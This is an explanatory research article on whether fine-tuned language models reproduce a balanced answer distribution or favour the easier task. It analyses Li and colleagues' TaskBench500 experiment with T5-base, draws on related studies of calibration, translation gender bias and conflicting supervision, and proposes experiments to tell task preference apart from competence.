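# Do language models trained on balanced multi-answer data reproduce the answer distribution, or favour the easier task?

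## What it means for a model to match a distribution of answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Many texts have several acceptable continuations, or answers. A training set contains these answers in certain proportions, called the *answer distribution*, and a model matches the distribution if its probabilities are in the same proportions. People who train models would like to rely on this, because choosing training data is much easier than editing a finished model. But Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, trained models on even mixtures of two tasks and found that the models gave more probability to answers from the easier task, meaning the one a model learns to higher accuracy when trained on it alone.

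Suppose a model is trained on a dataset that gives antonyms for a random half of its words and synonyms for the other half, with nothing in the input to show which is expected. This is a *balanced dataset* for a *task pair*, meaning two tasks that accept the same inputs but ask for different answers. The model is then given "large", a word that did not appear in the dataset (a *held-out* input). The antonym "small" and the synonym "big" are both acceptable answers, and nothing about the word makes one more likely than the other. If the model has learned the statistics of its data, it should assign each answer a probability of 0.5.

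Most words have more than one synonym, so the *probability mass* on synonyms is the sum of the probabilities of "big", "sizeable" and every other synonym on the list. To match the distribution, this sum should be one half. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum for answers that differ only in wording, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together.

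### How an answer gets its probability

A model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of these, one factor for each of the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model splits "sizeable" into the tokens "size" and "able". If it assigns probability 0.10 to "size" as the first token, 0.90 to "able" after "size", and 0.95 to stopping there, then the probability of "sizeable" is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.086. Researchers can compute this probability for any answer without having the model generate anything. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares models this way.

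Nearly all of the uncertainty in that example is in the first token. The same is true of "small" and "big". They start with different tokens, so the model has in effect divided its probability between antonym and synonym before it writes anything.

These probabilities come from training in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) start out random, and training adjusts them over a huge body of text until the model is good at predicting the next token or filling in blanked-out words. That text contains "large", "small" and "big" many times, in proportions that nobody chose. The second stage adapts the model to a particular task. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on the task's dataset and updates every parameter. *Prompt-tuning* freezes the model, puts new, artificial tokens in front of every input, and adjusts only the embeddings of those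 tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent them in the model.

Li and colleagues applied both methods to T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, and used 100 new tokens for prompt-tuning. Each embedding in T5-base has 768 numbers, so prompt-tuning adjusted about 77,000 numbers. With both methods, the model already favoured some outputs over others before it was trained on the balanced data.

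### What an uneven split costs

Pretraining and both kinds of adaptation usually minimise the *cross-entropy loss*. For each example, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer in the data, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero for an answer with probability 1 and 0.693 nats for an answer with probability 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

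This loss gives us a reason to expect matching. If $q$ is the distribution in the data and $p$ is the model's distribution, the average loss is $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$, which is lowest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*, and *strictly proper* if every other $p$ does worse. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to whole texts. The loss is lowest only when the model gives each token the right probability given the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the right probability for the text. The logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score that needs just the probability of the answer that actually occurred, which is a large practical advantage because there are so many possible texts to sum over.

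For "large", let $p$ be the probability of "small" and $1-p$ the probability of "big", with nothing left over for other words. On an even mixture the average loss is

$$L(p) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of the loss is zero where $1/p = 1/(1-p)$, which is at $p = 0.5$, and the loss rises on either side. So with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, training to the minimum on a 50/50 mixture gives a 50/50 output.

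| Split between "small" and "big" | Average loss (nats) | Excess over an even split (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 55/45 | 0.698 | 0.005 |
| 60/40 | 0.714 | 0.020 |
| 70/30 | 0.780 | 0.087 |
| 90/10 | 1.204 | 0.511 |

The loss curve is very flat near its minimum. A model that answers "small" one and a half times as often as "big", a 60/40 split, has a loss only 0.02 nats above the minimum, because the excess near $p = 0.5$ is roughly $2(p-0.5)^2$. If the same model doubled the probability of the right synonym at the expense of wrong words, the loss would fall by $\ln 2$ on the synonym half of the data and by 0.347 nats on average overall, about seventeen times the gain from evening out the 60/40 split. Training can therefore bring the loss most of the way to its minimum and still leave an obvious skew in the output.

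Training may still capture small gains if they are easy to achieve. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should leave no "easy wins", meaning that if a simple adjustment to a model's output would lower its loss, training will probably have made it. Scaling all the synonyms up and all the antonyms down by a constant factor seems very simple, at least where the model's internal state before the first token already encodes the odds of each kind of answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of their argument, but they assume that ordinary training leaves no easy wins, and this assumption implies only that models are *near* the optimum. Experiments are needed to determine whether 0.02 nats counts as near.

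Fine-tuning also doesn't meet the condition of unlimited data, because the datasets are small and trainers go through them repeatedly. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train models specifically to match distributions. They rely on cross-entropy for this only while the model underfits its data, which they take to mean one pass through the dataset or less. Li and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes. If each training word comes with a single answer, a model can eventually memorise that "rapid" went with "slow" and "shiny" with "glossy". Training loss is then lowest when the model is certain of the answer for every word in the set, which doesn't constrain the split for "large", a word outside the set.

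### Accuracy and calibration are different goals

Whether a 50/50 output for "large" is a fault depends on what the probabilities are for. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, separate two tasks that people give to the same models. *Distribution estimation* means reproducing the probabilities of whatever process generated the data. *Response prediction* means returning a single output that is as good as possible. Their example is a coin biased towards heads. An estimator should give heads its actual probability, while a predictor should call heads every time, since that is right most often.

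Matching the answer distribution can conflict with maximising accuracy. Suppose 60% of the answers in a dataset are antonyms and the rest are synonyms. A model that always gives the antonym agrees with the data 60% of the time, while a model that samples in the data's proportions agrees 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, which is 8 points lower. On an even mixture, both models agree 50% of the time. If any acceptable answer earns credit, both score 100%, even though one never produces a synonym, so this kind of accuracy cannot detect a mismatch in how often a model gives each acceptable answer. Checking that both answers appear is not enough either, because a 99/1 split would pass. Sorensen and colleagues treat *coverage* of the valid outputs as a separate aim from matching a target distribution.

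Calibration is closer to matching and easier to confuse with it. To test it, Nakkiran and colleagues take the model's most likely answer to each question and call its probability the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, among questions with 70% confidence, the answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. A model that splits evenly between "small" and "big" is calibrated if "right" means agreeing with the answer that the dataset happened to contain, because it has 50% confidence and is right half the time. If "right" means acceptable, the same model is always right at 50% confidence, so it is badly underconfident even though it matches its data perfectly.

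The calibration test also averages over questions, so a model can pass it without matching the distribution for any single input. Suppose the answer is an antonym in 90% of examples for one group of words and in 50% for an equally large group, and the model gives the antonym a probability of 70% for every word. The model is perfectly calibrated because antonyms are the answer in 70% of examples overall, even though its split is wrong for every word.

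The distinction matters for chat assistants because developers often finish training them with rewards for good responses. Wagner and Abend point out that a model maximises such a reward by putting all its probability on the best response; in practice, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model limits this. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, and that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration. Wagner and Abend would not call that a failure. They consider it a "category error" to read an assistant's output probabilities as its chances of being correct, because the training had another goal.

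That defence does not apply to a model that has just been fine-tuned on a balanced task pair. The data contain both answers in known proportions, the loss is cross-entropy, and no reward favours either answer. If the model's output is split 60/40, it has estimated the distribution wrongly.

### A pronoun with two translations

Finnish has a single pronoun, "hän", for "he" and "she", so "Hän on ystävällinen" can mean "He is kind" or "She is kind". Suppose trainers fine-tune a translation model on data in which half of such sentences are translated with "he" and half with "she", hoping that it will use the two equally. Li and colleagues mention ungendered pronouns as a case where acceptable answers form a distribution. They conclude from their word experiments that balancing the fine-tuning data is not enough to overcome biases from pretraining.

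How a system chooses its output can make a slight mismatch much worse. Many systems take the most likely token at each step, a setting known as temperature 0, instead of sampling from their probabilities. The earlier 60/40 split, which added 0.02 nats to the loss, then comes out as "he" in every sentence.

Deployed translation systems lean towards the masculine. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested translation into English from six languages without gendered pronouns. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate chose masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) found that every system they tested, including GPT-5, favoured masculine forms when translating occupation names from Basque into Spanish and French. Women make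 up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque labour statistics, but the systems' average bias score for that word in Spanish corresponds to masculine forms in roughly 85% of translations.

Murillo and colleagues ran several of the models at temperature 0, where a modest preference for one form in each sentence is enough to produce a lopsided count, so the 85% is not a probability inside the models. They also compared the results with the labour market. Nobody knows what share of housekeepers is masculine in the models' training text, and Spanish uses the masculine as its default form, so the models could be reproducing their data faithfully and still produce results this skewed.

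Reports are mixed on whether better-balanced data correct gender bias. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes work by Costa-jussà and de Jorge, who reduced a translation model's bias by fine-tuning it on a gender-balanced corpus, even when the corpus came from a different subject area. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) covers versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that Bartl and Leavy (2024) had fine-tuned on text with gendered terms replaced by gender-neutral wording. Singular "they" became much more probable, but masculine continuations were still the most probable after gender-neutral nouns.

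Zahraei and Emami had the most success. Their fine-tuned version of mBART-50, an open translation model, reached 87.6% accuracy on their test sentences, against 35.4% for GPT-4. But they trained it to write "one" wherever the pronoun was ambiguous, which gives each sentence a single correct answer. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can override a habit from pretraining, but not whether it can teach a model to split its answers evenly. Testing that requires data with a known proportion of each answer, and measuring the probability the model assigns to each. Antonyms and synonyms are convenient for this because dictionaries list the acceptable answers.

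## The experiment with balanced pairs of tasks

The finding that models favour the easier of two equally common kinds of answer comes from Section 7 of the paper that Li and colleagues presented in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Most of the paper is about how well a pretrained model adapts to new tasks, and there the researchers give a model full credit for any acceptable answer. In Section 7 they ask whether the model also gives the acceptable answers in the same proportions as its training data.

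### The benchmark and the training conditions

To study difficulty, Li and colleagues wrote a program that generates 500 tasks of varying difficulty, each with a list of acceptable answers for every input. They called the collection TaskBench500.

The simplest tasks, which the paper calls *atomic*, take a single word or name as input. Lexical tasks come from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Their answers are antonyms, synonyms, hyponyms (more specific words, as "spaniel" is for "dog") or entailments (words that the input implies, as "live" implies "exist"), in English or Spanish. Factual tasks come from Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, and have answers such as a person's father, political party or place of birth. Random tasks pair each word with an arbitrary other word, so a model can only memorise them. Other atomic tasks have true-or-false answers, such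 as whether a word is a noun. The rest of the 500 tasks combine atomic tasks, for example by chaining them (the mother of a country's head of state) or by applying one to every word in a list.

For an ordinary task, the program picks an input and then picks one of its acceptable answers at random with equal probability. For tasks on single words, it keeps the test words out of the training set.

The authors used T5-base throughout and trained it by fine-tuning and by prompt-tuning, each with the full training set and with only 32 examples. They repeated the 32-example runs on several random subsets and averaged the results. The table shows the model's accuracy on held-out inputs for atomic tasks and for *unions*, which accept any answer from either of two tasks. The union figures come from the paper's separate experiment on combining tasks.

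| Training condition | Parameters adjusted | Accuracy on atomic tasks | Accuracy on unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all data | 220 million | 46.9% | 31.2% |
| Prompt-tuning, all data | about 77,000 | 42.6% | 25.1% |
| Fine-tuning, 32 examples | 220 million | 33.6% | 17.3% |
| Prompt-tuning, 32 examples | about 77,000 | 32.4% | 18.4% |

These numbers are low. The atomic tasks include true-or-false tasks, where guessing is right about half the time, so the average for tasks that ask for a word is probably even lower. Even with full fine-tuning, the model gave an unacceptable answer to more than two thirds of the held-out inputs for unions.

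### From two tasks to one training set

The procedure starts with two atomic tasks from the same category that share at least some inputs. For example, the father and mother tasks can both take Elizabeth I of England as an input. The answers are Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn, and a union of the two tasks accepts either. The benchmark's own list of unions includes all six pairings of antonyms, synonyms, hyponyms and entailments in each language, and factual pairings such as place of birth with record label. Li and colleagues say they considered all possible pairs within each category, but they don't give the number. They could have learned little from pairs of random tasks, since a model can't work out a random partner for a word it hasn't seen.

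The authors then rank the two tasks by the held-out accuracy of a model trained on each one alone. They do this separately for each training condition, so a task could be the easier of its pair under fine-tuning and the harder under prompt-tuning. The ranking also depends on the partner, since synonyms might be easier than one task and harder than another. Although the paper describes the favoured task as "easier to learn", the ranking doesn't take the speed of learning into account.

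Next they build the training set for the union, with equal numbers of examples from the easier and harder tasks. This differs from the benchmark's usual method. If a word has one antonym and four synonyms, a program that picks evenly among all five answers will pick the antonym 20% of the time. Balancing the examples raises the antonym's share to 50%, however many synonyms there are.

Balancing is harder when the tasks apply to different kinds of input. In the appendix's example, political party mostly applies to politicians, while position played on a sports team mostly applies to athletes. For such pairs, the training set includes every input that works for both tasks, plus equal numbers sampled from each task's own inputs. It can therefore contain many inputs for which only one task has an answer.

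The data can therefore be balanced overall without being balanced for each kind of input. Suppose a model is trained on hundreds of politicians with their parties and hundreds of athletes with their positions, and is then given a new politician who used to play football. Both answers are acceptable, but the training data makes a party the more likely one. Even an ideal learner might not split its probability evenly. But there is no obvious reason for this effect to favour the easier task, so over many pairs it should mostly add noise.

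After pairing inputs with answers, the researchers shuffled the whole dataset so that neither task would tend to come first. In the 32-example conditions, a random subset of the balanced dataset will often be uneven, with a split such as 18 to 14, but the easier task is no more likely than the harder one to have more examples.

The paper doesn't make clear how often the same input appears with both kinds of answer. In the introduction, the authors describe labelling half of the words with an antonym and half with a synonym, which suggests one answer per word. In the appendix, they explain that shuffling should put an input's easier answer before its harder answer about half of the time, which makes sense only if the input appears with both. (The sentence as printed gives the same order twice, apparently by mistake.)

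The difference matters because a model can memorise single answers. But if "large" appears once with "small" and once with "big", the model can reach the lowest training loss only by splitting its probability evenly between those two answers.

### Scoring the answers

The authors test the trained model on new inputs for which both tasks have answers. For such an input $x'$, let $f_e(x')$ be the set of acceptable answers for the easier task and $f_h(x')$ the set for the harder task. The model's probability mass on each is

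$$m_e(x') = \sum_{y \in f_e(x')} p(y \mid x'), \qquad m_h(x') = \sum_{y \in f_h(x')} p(y \mid x')$$

They average $m_e$ and $m_h$ over the test inputs for each pair, then over all pairs. This gives one number for the easier tasks and one for the harder tasks in each training condition.

When an answer is acceptable for both tasks, the authors add its probability to both sums. They say this is rare. That is probably true for antonyms and synonyms, but entailments and synonyms may overlap more often, since the benchmark has a separate task whose answers are both entailments and synonyms of the input ("be" and "exist" for "live").

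Counting an answer towards both tasks cannot change which task has the higher total. Suppose the model assigns a total probability of 0.06 to answers that are both synonyms and entailments, 0.10 to other synonyms and 0.04 to other entailments. The totals are then 0.16 for synonyms and 0.10 for entailments. The difference is 0.06 with or without the shared answers, but including them lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.6, which makes the model look more even-handed in relative terms.

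Adding up probabilities could favour tasks with many acceptable answers, because their sums have more terms. Suppose a model gives 0.12 to a word's only antonym and 0.03 to each of five synonyms. The synonyms have the higher total, 0.15 to 0.12, although the antonym is four times as probable as any of them. To check for this, the authors also compared only the most probable answer from each task. They report a similar overall trend, in which the easier task's top answer tended to get more probability than the harder task's, but they give no figures. Longer lists of answers therefore do not seem to explain the whole gap.

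### More probability for the easier task

In all four training conditions, the easier task received more probability mass on average than the harder one. This held whether training adjusted 220 million parameters or 77,000, and whether it used the full dataset or 32 examples.

The averages for the easier and harder tasks appear only as bars in a chart, so their exact values are hard to determine. The text gives numbers for only one pair of tasks. On held-out words, the model put an average of 13% of its probability on antonyms, the easier task, and 8% on entailments. The text doesn't specify which of the four conditions these numbers come from.

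Together the two tasks received 21%, which leaves about 79% for strings on neither list, or slightly more if any answer counted twice. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the model often gives probability to other answers, but they don't describe them. Some could be reasonable words that WordNet doesn't list, but the low accuracy on unions suggests that many were wrong.

Ignoring other answers, 13% to 8% is a split of about 62/38. That is a noticeable skew for data with equal numbers of both, but it accounts for very little of the model's error, nearly all of which comes from the probability it gives to other strings. Suppose a word has one antonym and one entailment, and the model gives them exactly 13% and 8%. Its average loss on a balanced pair of examples is 2.28 nats. Evening out the split to 10.5% each would reduce the loss by 0.03 nats. Moving all of the remaining probability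 onto the two answers, in equal parts, would then reduce it by another 1.56 nats, to its minimum.

A gap in mass also doesn't show how often the model attempts each task. The model could attempt antonyms more often, or it could attempt both tasks equally often but produce the right word more often for antonyms.

The averages over pairs are averages of probability mass, so pairs on which the model does well count for more than pairs on which it mostly fails. For example, if the easier task gets 0.40 and the harder task 0.20 in one pair, and the easier task gets 0.03 and the harder task 0.05 in another, the averages are 0.215 and 0.125. The easier task has a clear lead on average, even though the harder task gets more in the second pair. The chart includes standard errors, but the authors don't report how many pairs showed the effect. They claim that the model "tends to" favour the easier task,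 which allows for exceptions.

### What the authors concluded

Li and colleagues interpret the result as a bias left over from pretraining. A pretrained model has inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some patterns over others when the data allow both. Li and colleagues use the difficulty of a task as a measure of these biases. If the model adapts to antonyms more successfully than to entailments, they take this to mean that antonyms fit its existing biases better. On their account, training on balanced data does not remove this preference, so the model assigns extra probability to the easier answers.

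Prompt-tuning adjusts so few numbers that its failure to match the data might be due to a lack of capacity. Full fine-tuning can fit much more complicated data, and in the same paper it eventually memorised even random word pairs, yet the fully fine-tuned model still favoured the easier task. The authors conclude that even methods and models with the capacity to fit complex tasks keep "residual biases from pretraining" that affect their predictions.

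They draw a lesson about fairness from this: "simply debiasing a fine-tuning dataset is insufficient to overcome biases from pretraining." They did not test pronoun translation, though. One of their factual tasks asks for a person's sex or gender, but they report no separate results for it, so they are extrapolating from averages over many word relations and facts.

Li and colleagues state the cause in slightly different ways. In the abstract, they write that the failure to match is "explained by mismatches in the intrinsic difficulty of predicting individual labels". In Section 7, they say that the model's predictions align with its inductive biases, which is a claim about a correlation. The measurements fit the second wording more closely, because Li and colleagues ranked whole tasks by accuracy and did not measure the difficulty of individual answers. They also never varied a task's difficulty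 while keeping everything else the same.

### A related result on a larger model

No one appears to have published a replication of the task-pair experiment on a newer or larger model. All the direct evidence comes from T5-base, which is tiny by current standards.

The closest later work is Chen (2026), *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*. Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about thirty times as many parameters as T5-base, on mathematics problems whose answers followed two incompatible conventions. The training set had 864 examples of each convention, and Chen trained the model on it three times over. Chen then sampled answers to test problems, excluded those that were wrong under both conventions, and measured the proportion of the rest that followed each convention.

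When the two conventions had equal numbers of examples, the one that pretraining had not favoured made up 45.3% of the correct answers, against an expected 50%. The shortfall is about twice the standard deviation between runs with different random seeds. When Chen reduced that convention to a third of the data, its share fell to 31.2%, against an expected 33.3%. So the model followed the proportions in its data fairly closely, but both times it used the convention favoured by pretraining more often than expected.

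The lean also remained when Chen changed the order of the examples. Nine arrangements that mixed or alternated the two conventions all gave shares below half, between 40.7% and 49.2%. Training on all of one convention before the other had a far larger effect, and the convention that came last made up 86.9% of correct answers. Li and colleagues shuffled their data, so an effect of this kind is unlikely to explain their result.

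In one of Chen's evenly alternating arrangements, the convention that pretraining had not favoured made up 44.8% of the correct answers on problems that the model solved in all four attempts, but only 34.9% on problems that it solved in some attempts and not others. The model seems to revert to the convention that pretraining favoured more often when the mathematics is harder for it.

This result, from a much larger model and with wrong answers excluded from the count, supports the idea that a preference from pretraining can survive balanced fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the preference is for the easier task, because Chen never trained the model on each convention alone to see which it learned better. In the synthetic data used to compare orderings, one of the conventions also contradicts ordinary mathematics, so there was a more specific reason for the model to avoid it than for T5-base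 to avoid entailments.

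## Two explanations for the gap between easier and harder answers

T5-base puts 13% of its probability on antonyms and 8% on entailments. It may prefer antonyms, or it may attempt both tasks equally often but fail more often at entailments. Li and colleagues don't separate these explanations, and no one appears to have done so for their experiment since. For now, any answer has to come from analysing their design and published figures.

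### Task share and competence

It helps to picture the model picking a task and then looking for an answer. The *task share* of antonyms is the probability that the model attempts an antonym instead of an entailment. Its *competence* at antonyms is the probability that its answer is acceptable, given that it attempts one. The mass on a task's acceptable answers is then a product:

$$\text{mass on acceptable answers} = \text{task share} \times \text{competence}$$

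Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, use a similar formula for models that see examples of several tasks in one prompt:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Summing this over the acceptable answers to one task gives the product above, provided that attempts at other tasks rarely produce answers on that task's list. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) had earlier written the formula, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, as an integral over hidden "concepts" that a model infers from its prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) start from the same idea in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In all three papers, the prompt indicates which task is likely.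 The fine-tuned T5-base receives only a bare word, so its task share has to come from its training and from the word itself.

Xiong and colleagues call their formula an over-simplification, and a neural network does not have to choose a task before it answers. Still, some evidence suggests that larger models use two separate steps. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. On antonym prompts, the output of some heads translates into words that describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse", while other heads produce candidate answers.

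The two steps are not independent, though. When Yang and colleagues strengthened the heads that describe the task, more of the answering heads produced the right answer. A weak signal about the task can therefore lower competence as well as task share. The formula is still good enough for working out what the 13% and 8% could mean.

### Two models with the same 13% and 8%

A hypothetical even-handed model attempts antonyms and entailments equally often, and its competence is 26% at antonyms and 16% at entailments. A hypothetical biased model has a competence of 21% at both, but it attempts antonyms 62% of the time.

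| | Even-handed model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Task share, antonyms / entailments | 50% / 50% | 62% / 38% |
| Competence, antonyms / entailments | 26% / 16% | 21% / 21% |
| Mass on acceptable answers | 13% / 8% | 13% / 8% |
| Mass on failed attempts | 37% / 42% | 49% / 30% |

Only the biased model favours the easier task. The even-handed model attempts each task as often as that task appears in the data, but it has learned fewer entailments.

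These two explanations are points on a continuous range. The formula has three unknowns (the share of attempts that go to antonyms and the model's competence at each task), but there are only two measurements, so any antonym share between 13% and 92% is compatible with the published figures. For example, a model that favours the harder task, attempting antonyms only 40% of the time, would also produce 13% antonyms and 8% entailments if its competence were 32.5% at antonyms and 13.3% at entailments.

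Excluding wrong answers doesn't separate the two explanations, because the acceptable answers split 62/38 for both models in the table. Comparing only the top answer for each task, as Li and colleagues did in their additional check, doesn't separate them either, because a model that knows fewer entailments will usually give less probability to its best one. Chen's comparison of two mathematical conventions, which excluded answers that were wrong under both, is less affected because the same problems could be answered in either convention. But if the model made more mistakes in the less familiar convention, that convention's share of the correct answers would also be lower.

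### The ranking already measures competence

The competence explanation is hard to avoid because Li and colleagues ranked the tasks by held-out accuracy, which is close to competence. Accuracy counts only the model's top answer, while competence counts all of its probability, but a model that does better on one will usually do better on the other.

Suppose a model learns two tasks together, attempts each exactly half of the time, and is as competent at each as if it had learned that task alone. Each task's mass is then half the model's competence at it, so the task with the higher competence gets more. That would be the easier task in nearly every pair, even though the model has no preference for it. The finding that the easier task gets more mass therefore largely repeats the ranking that the authors started with.

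The extreme cases are the 16 unions, out of the benchmark's 57, that combine a task such as antonyms with a random task, which no model can do on held-out words. Even a model that attempted the random task half of the time would put almost no probability mass on the correct answers to that task, so it would seem to overwhelmingly prefer antonyms.

The objection would matter less if competence were close to 100%, because mass and task share would then be nearly the same. But even with full fine-tuning, accuracy on atomic tasks averaged 46.9%, and true-or-false tasks probably inflate that figure.

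A better estimate comes from the paper's experiment on combining tasks. For each training condition, Li and colleagues fitted a line that predicts accuracy on a union from the average accuracy on its two component tasks. With full fine-tuning, the predicted union accuracy is 1.24 times the component accuracy plus 0.02. A least-squares line passes through the averages of both variables, so the average union accuracy of 31.2% corresponds to a component accuracy of about 24%. The same calculation gives about 19% for full prompt-tuning and 11% to 12% for the two conditions with 32 examples. Unions with random tasks lower these estimates, but the estimates are much closer to the 16–26% competence in the table than to 100%.

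The result isn't a pure tautology, because the ranking comes from models that learned one task and the masses come from models that learned two, so joint training could have changed the order. The test inputs also differ. The accuracy for position on a sports team comes mostly from athletes, while the paired test uses only people who also have a political party, and a model could be good at the positions of famous footballers but bad at those of politicians who used to play. These differences weaken the link between the ranking and competence, but they give no reason to think that preference, rather than competence, produced the gap.

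The competence explanation fits the wording of Li and colleagues' abstract, where they attribute the gap to the difficulty of the labels. It fits their lesson about debiasing less well. There they seem to have in mind a model that could give either answer but leans towards one because of its pretraining.

### Words that fit only one task

Even if researchers could measure task share directly, 50% would not always be the right baseline, because the training data are balanced overall but not necessarily for each kind of input.

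Antonyms and entailments, the only pair for which the paper gives figures, are an example. WordNet lists entailments only for verbs, while many of its antonyms are adjectives. A balanced training set for this pair is therefore likely to contain many adjectives with antonyms and many verbs with entailments. Every test word has to fit both tasks, so each can be used as a verb. If the model learned that verbs usually go with entailments, it should attempt entailments more than half the time on these words.

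That would push the result in the opposite direction to what Li and colleagues found, so uneven inputs are unlikely to explain the easier task's lead in this pair, and may have hidden part of it. In other pairs, they could instead exaggerate the lead. To find out, researchers would have to estimate the proportions for inputs similar to each test input, or train only on inputs that fit both tasks.

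The formula works best when applied to each word separately, because the published figures are averages over many words and the average of a product isn't generally the product of the averages. Suppose a model attempts antonyms 80% of the time for half of the words, with a competence of 36%, and 20% of the time for the other half, with a competence of 16%. Its average task share is 50% and its average competence is 26%, but its average mass on antonyms is 16%, not 13%. A model that tends to attempt whichever task it can do for a given word will put more mass on both tasks than the averages suggest.

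### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The test that needs the least work uses models that Li and colleagues had already trained. For each pair of tasks, it measures how much probability each single-task model puts on acceptable answers for the paired test words. If the antonym model puts 26% on acceptable antonyms and the entailment model puts 16% on acceptable entailments, splitting evenly between the tasks would give exactly the observed 13% and 8%, and competence alone would explain the gap. If both models put 21% on acceptable answers, a difference in competence can't explain it.

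The same comparison works across all pairs at once. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{m_e}{m_h} = \ln\frac{s_e}{s_h} + \ln\frac{c_e}{c_h}$$

Here $m$ is mass, $s$ is task share and $c$ is competence, with subscripts $e$ for the easier task and $h$ for the harder one. If task shares are even ($s_e = s_h$), the mass ratio $m_e/m_h$ should equal the competence ratio $c_e/c_h$ in every pair, apart from noise. If models also prefer easier tasks, the mass ratio should be consistently larger than the competence ratio.

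A single-task baseline is reliable only if a model's competence at each task stays the same when it learns both together, and it may not. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of fictional people. Half of the people had a second biography with a contradictory fact, such as a different university. Versions of the models trained on only one biography per person gave the recorded fact a probability of 60% to 66%. Splitting that evenly between two contradictory facts would give each 30% to 33%, but the models trained on both gave each fact 34% to 43%. A likely reason is that people with two biographies appeared twice as often in training. A fair baseline needs to match both what the model learns about each input and how often it sees that input.

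Another control is to choose pairs of tasks at which the model is equally competent, so that any remaining gap must come from task share. Pham and colleagues' data come close to this, since both universities had meaningless names like "Ukopnwm" and "Ohfgrgr", and neither was easier to learn.

| Model | Probability of one fact / the contradictory fact | Probability of the fact when trained on it alone |
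|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 43% / 41% | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% / 40% | 65% |
| OPT-2.7B | 34% / 35% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% / 37% | 60% |

The gap between the two answers nearly disappears when difficulty is matched, but the averages could hide a strong lean towards one fact for each person. The facts were assigned at random, so there was little to favour one set over the other, and these leanings would nearly cancel out. The models do seem to have leaned this way to some extent. When Pham and colleagues asked about each person with five different wordings, GPT-2 XL gave each of the two facts as its top answer at least once for only 49% of people, compared with 65% to 69% for the other models. A matched experiment on task pairs would need to report the split for individual words as well as the average. Matching also removes the difference that defines an easier task, so researchers would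 need another measure of ease, such as how quickly the model learns each task.

The wrong answers can also help distinguish the two explanations. Much of the 79% that T5-base put on other strings presumably went to failed attempts at one task or the other. As the last row of the earlier table shows, these attempts should lean slightly towards entailments (42% to 37%) if competence explains the gap, and heavily towards antonyms (49% to 30%) if preference does. Because these predictions go in opposite directions, examining the wrong answers is the most decisive of the tests that need no new training.

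Yang and colleagues give an example of how to sort such errors. They showed a model the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" and asked it to complete "Bluesmobile". The intended task was to name the producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". That is the wrong producer but a plausible country, and the heads for the country task were more active on ambiguous prompts like this one. Other errors are harder to classify. The same model sometimes answered "The Blues Brothers", the film in which the car appears, which is an association rather than an attempt at either task. With antonyms and synonyms, a failed attempt at one could even count as a success at the other, because the two appear in such similar contexts. Researchers would have to sort the errors without knowing which classification would favour the result they hoped for, and leave some errors unclassified.

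A more direct approach is to tell the model which task to do. If the task share of antonyms is then close to 100%, the mass on acceptable antonyms measures competence. But models don't always comply. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave versions of GPT-3 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well, such as classifying reviews by sentiment or by whether they were about a film or a restaurant. They then tested cases where the rules disagreed. Telling the original GPT-3 to use the less standard rule lowered its agreement with that rule by 2.4 percentage points. In a version trained to follow instructions, agreement rose by 24.2 points, but only to about 55%.

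After fine-tuning on bare words, T5-base would probably do no better with an instruction it had never seen. Putting the label in the training data would solve this. Researchers could train one model on the usual balanced set and another on the same examples with "antonym" or "entailment" in front of each word. The second model learns both tasks from the same data, so it gives a better estimate than two single-task models of how well a jointly trained model can do each task.

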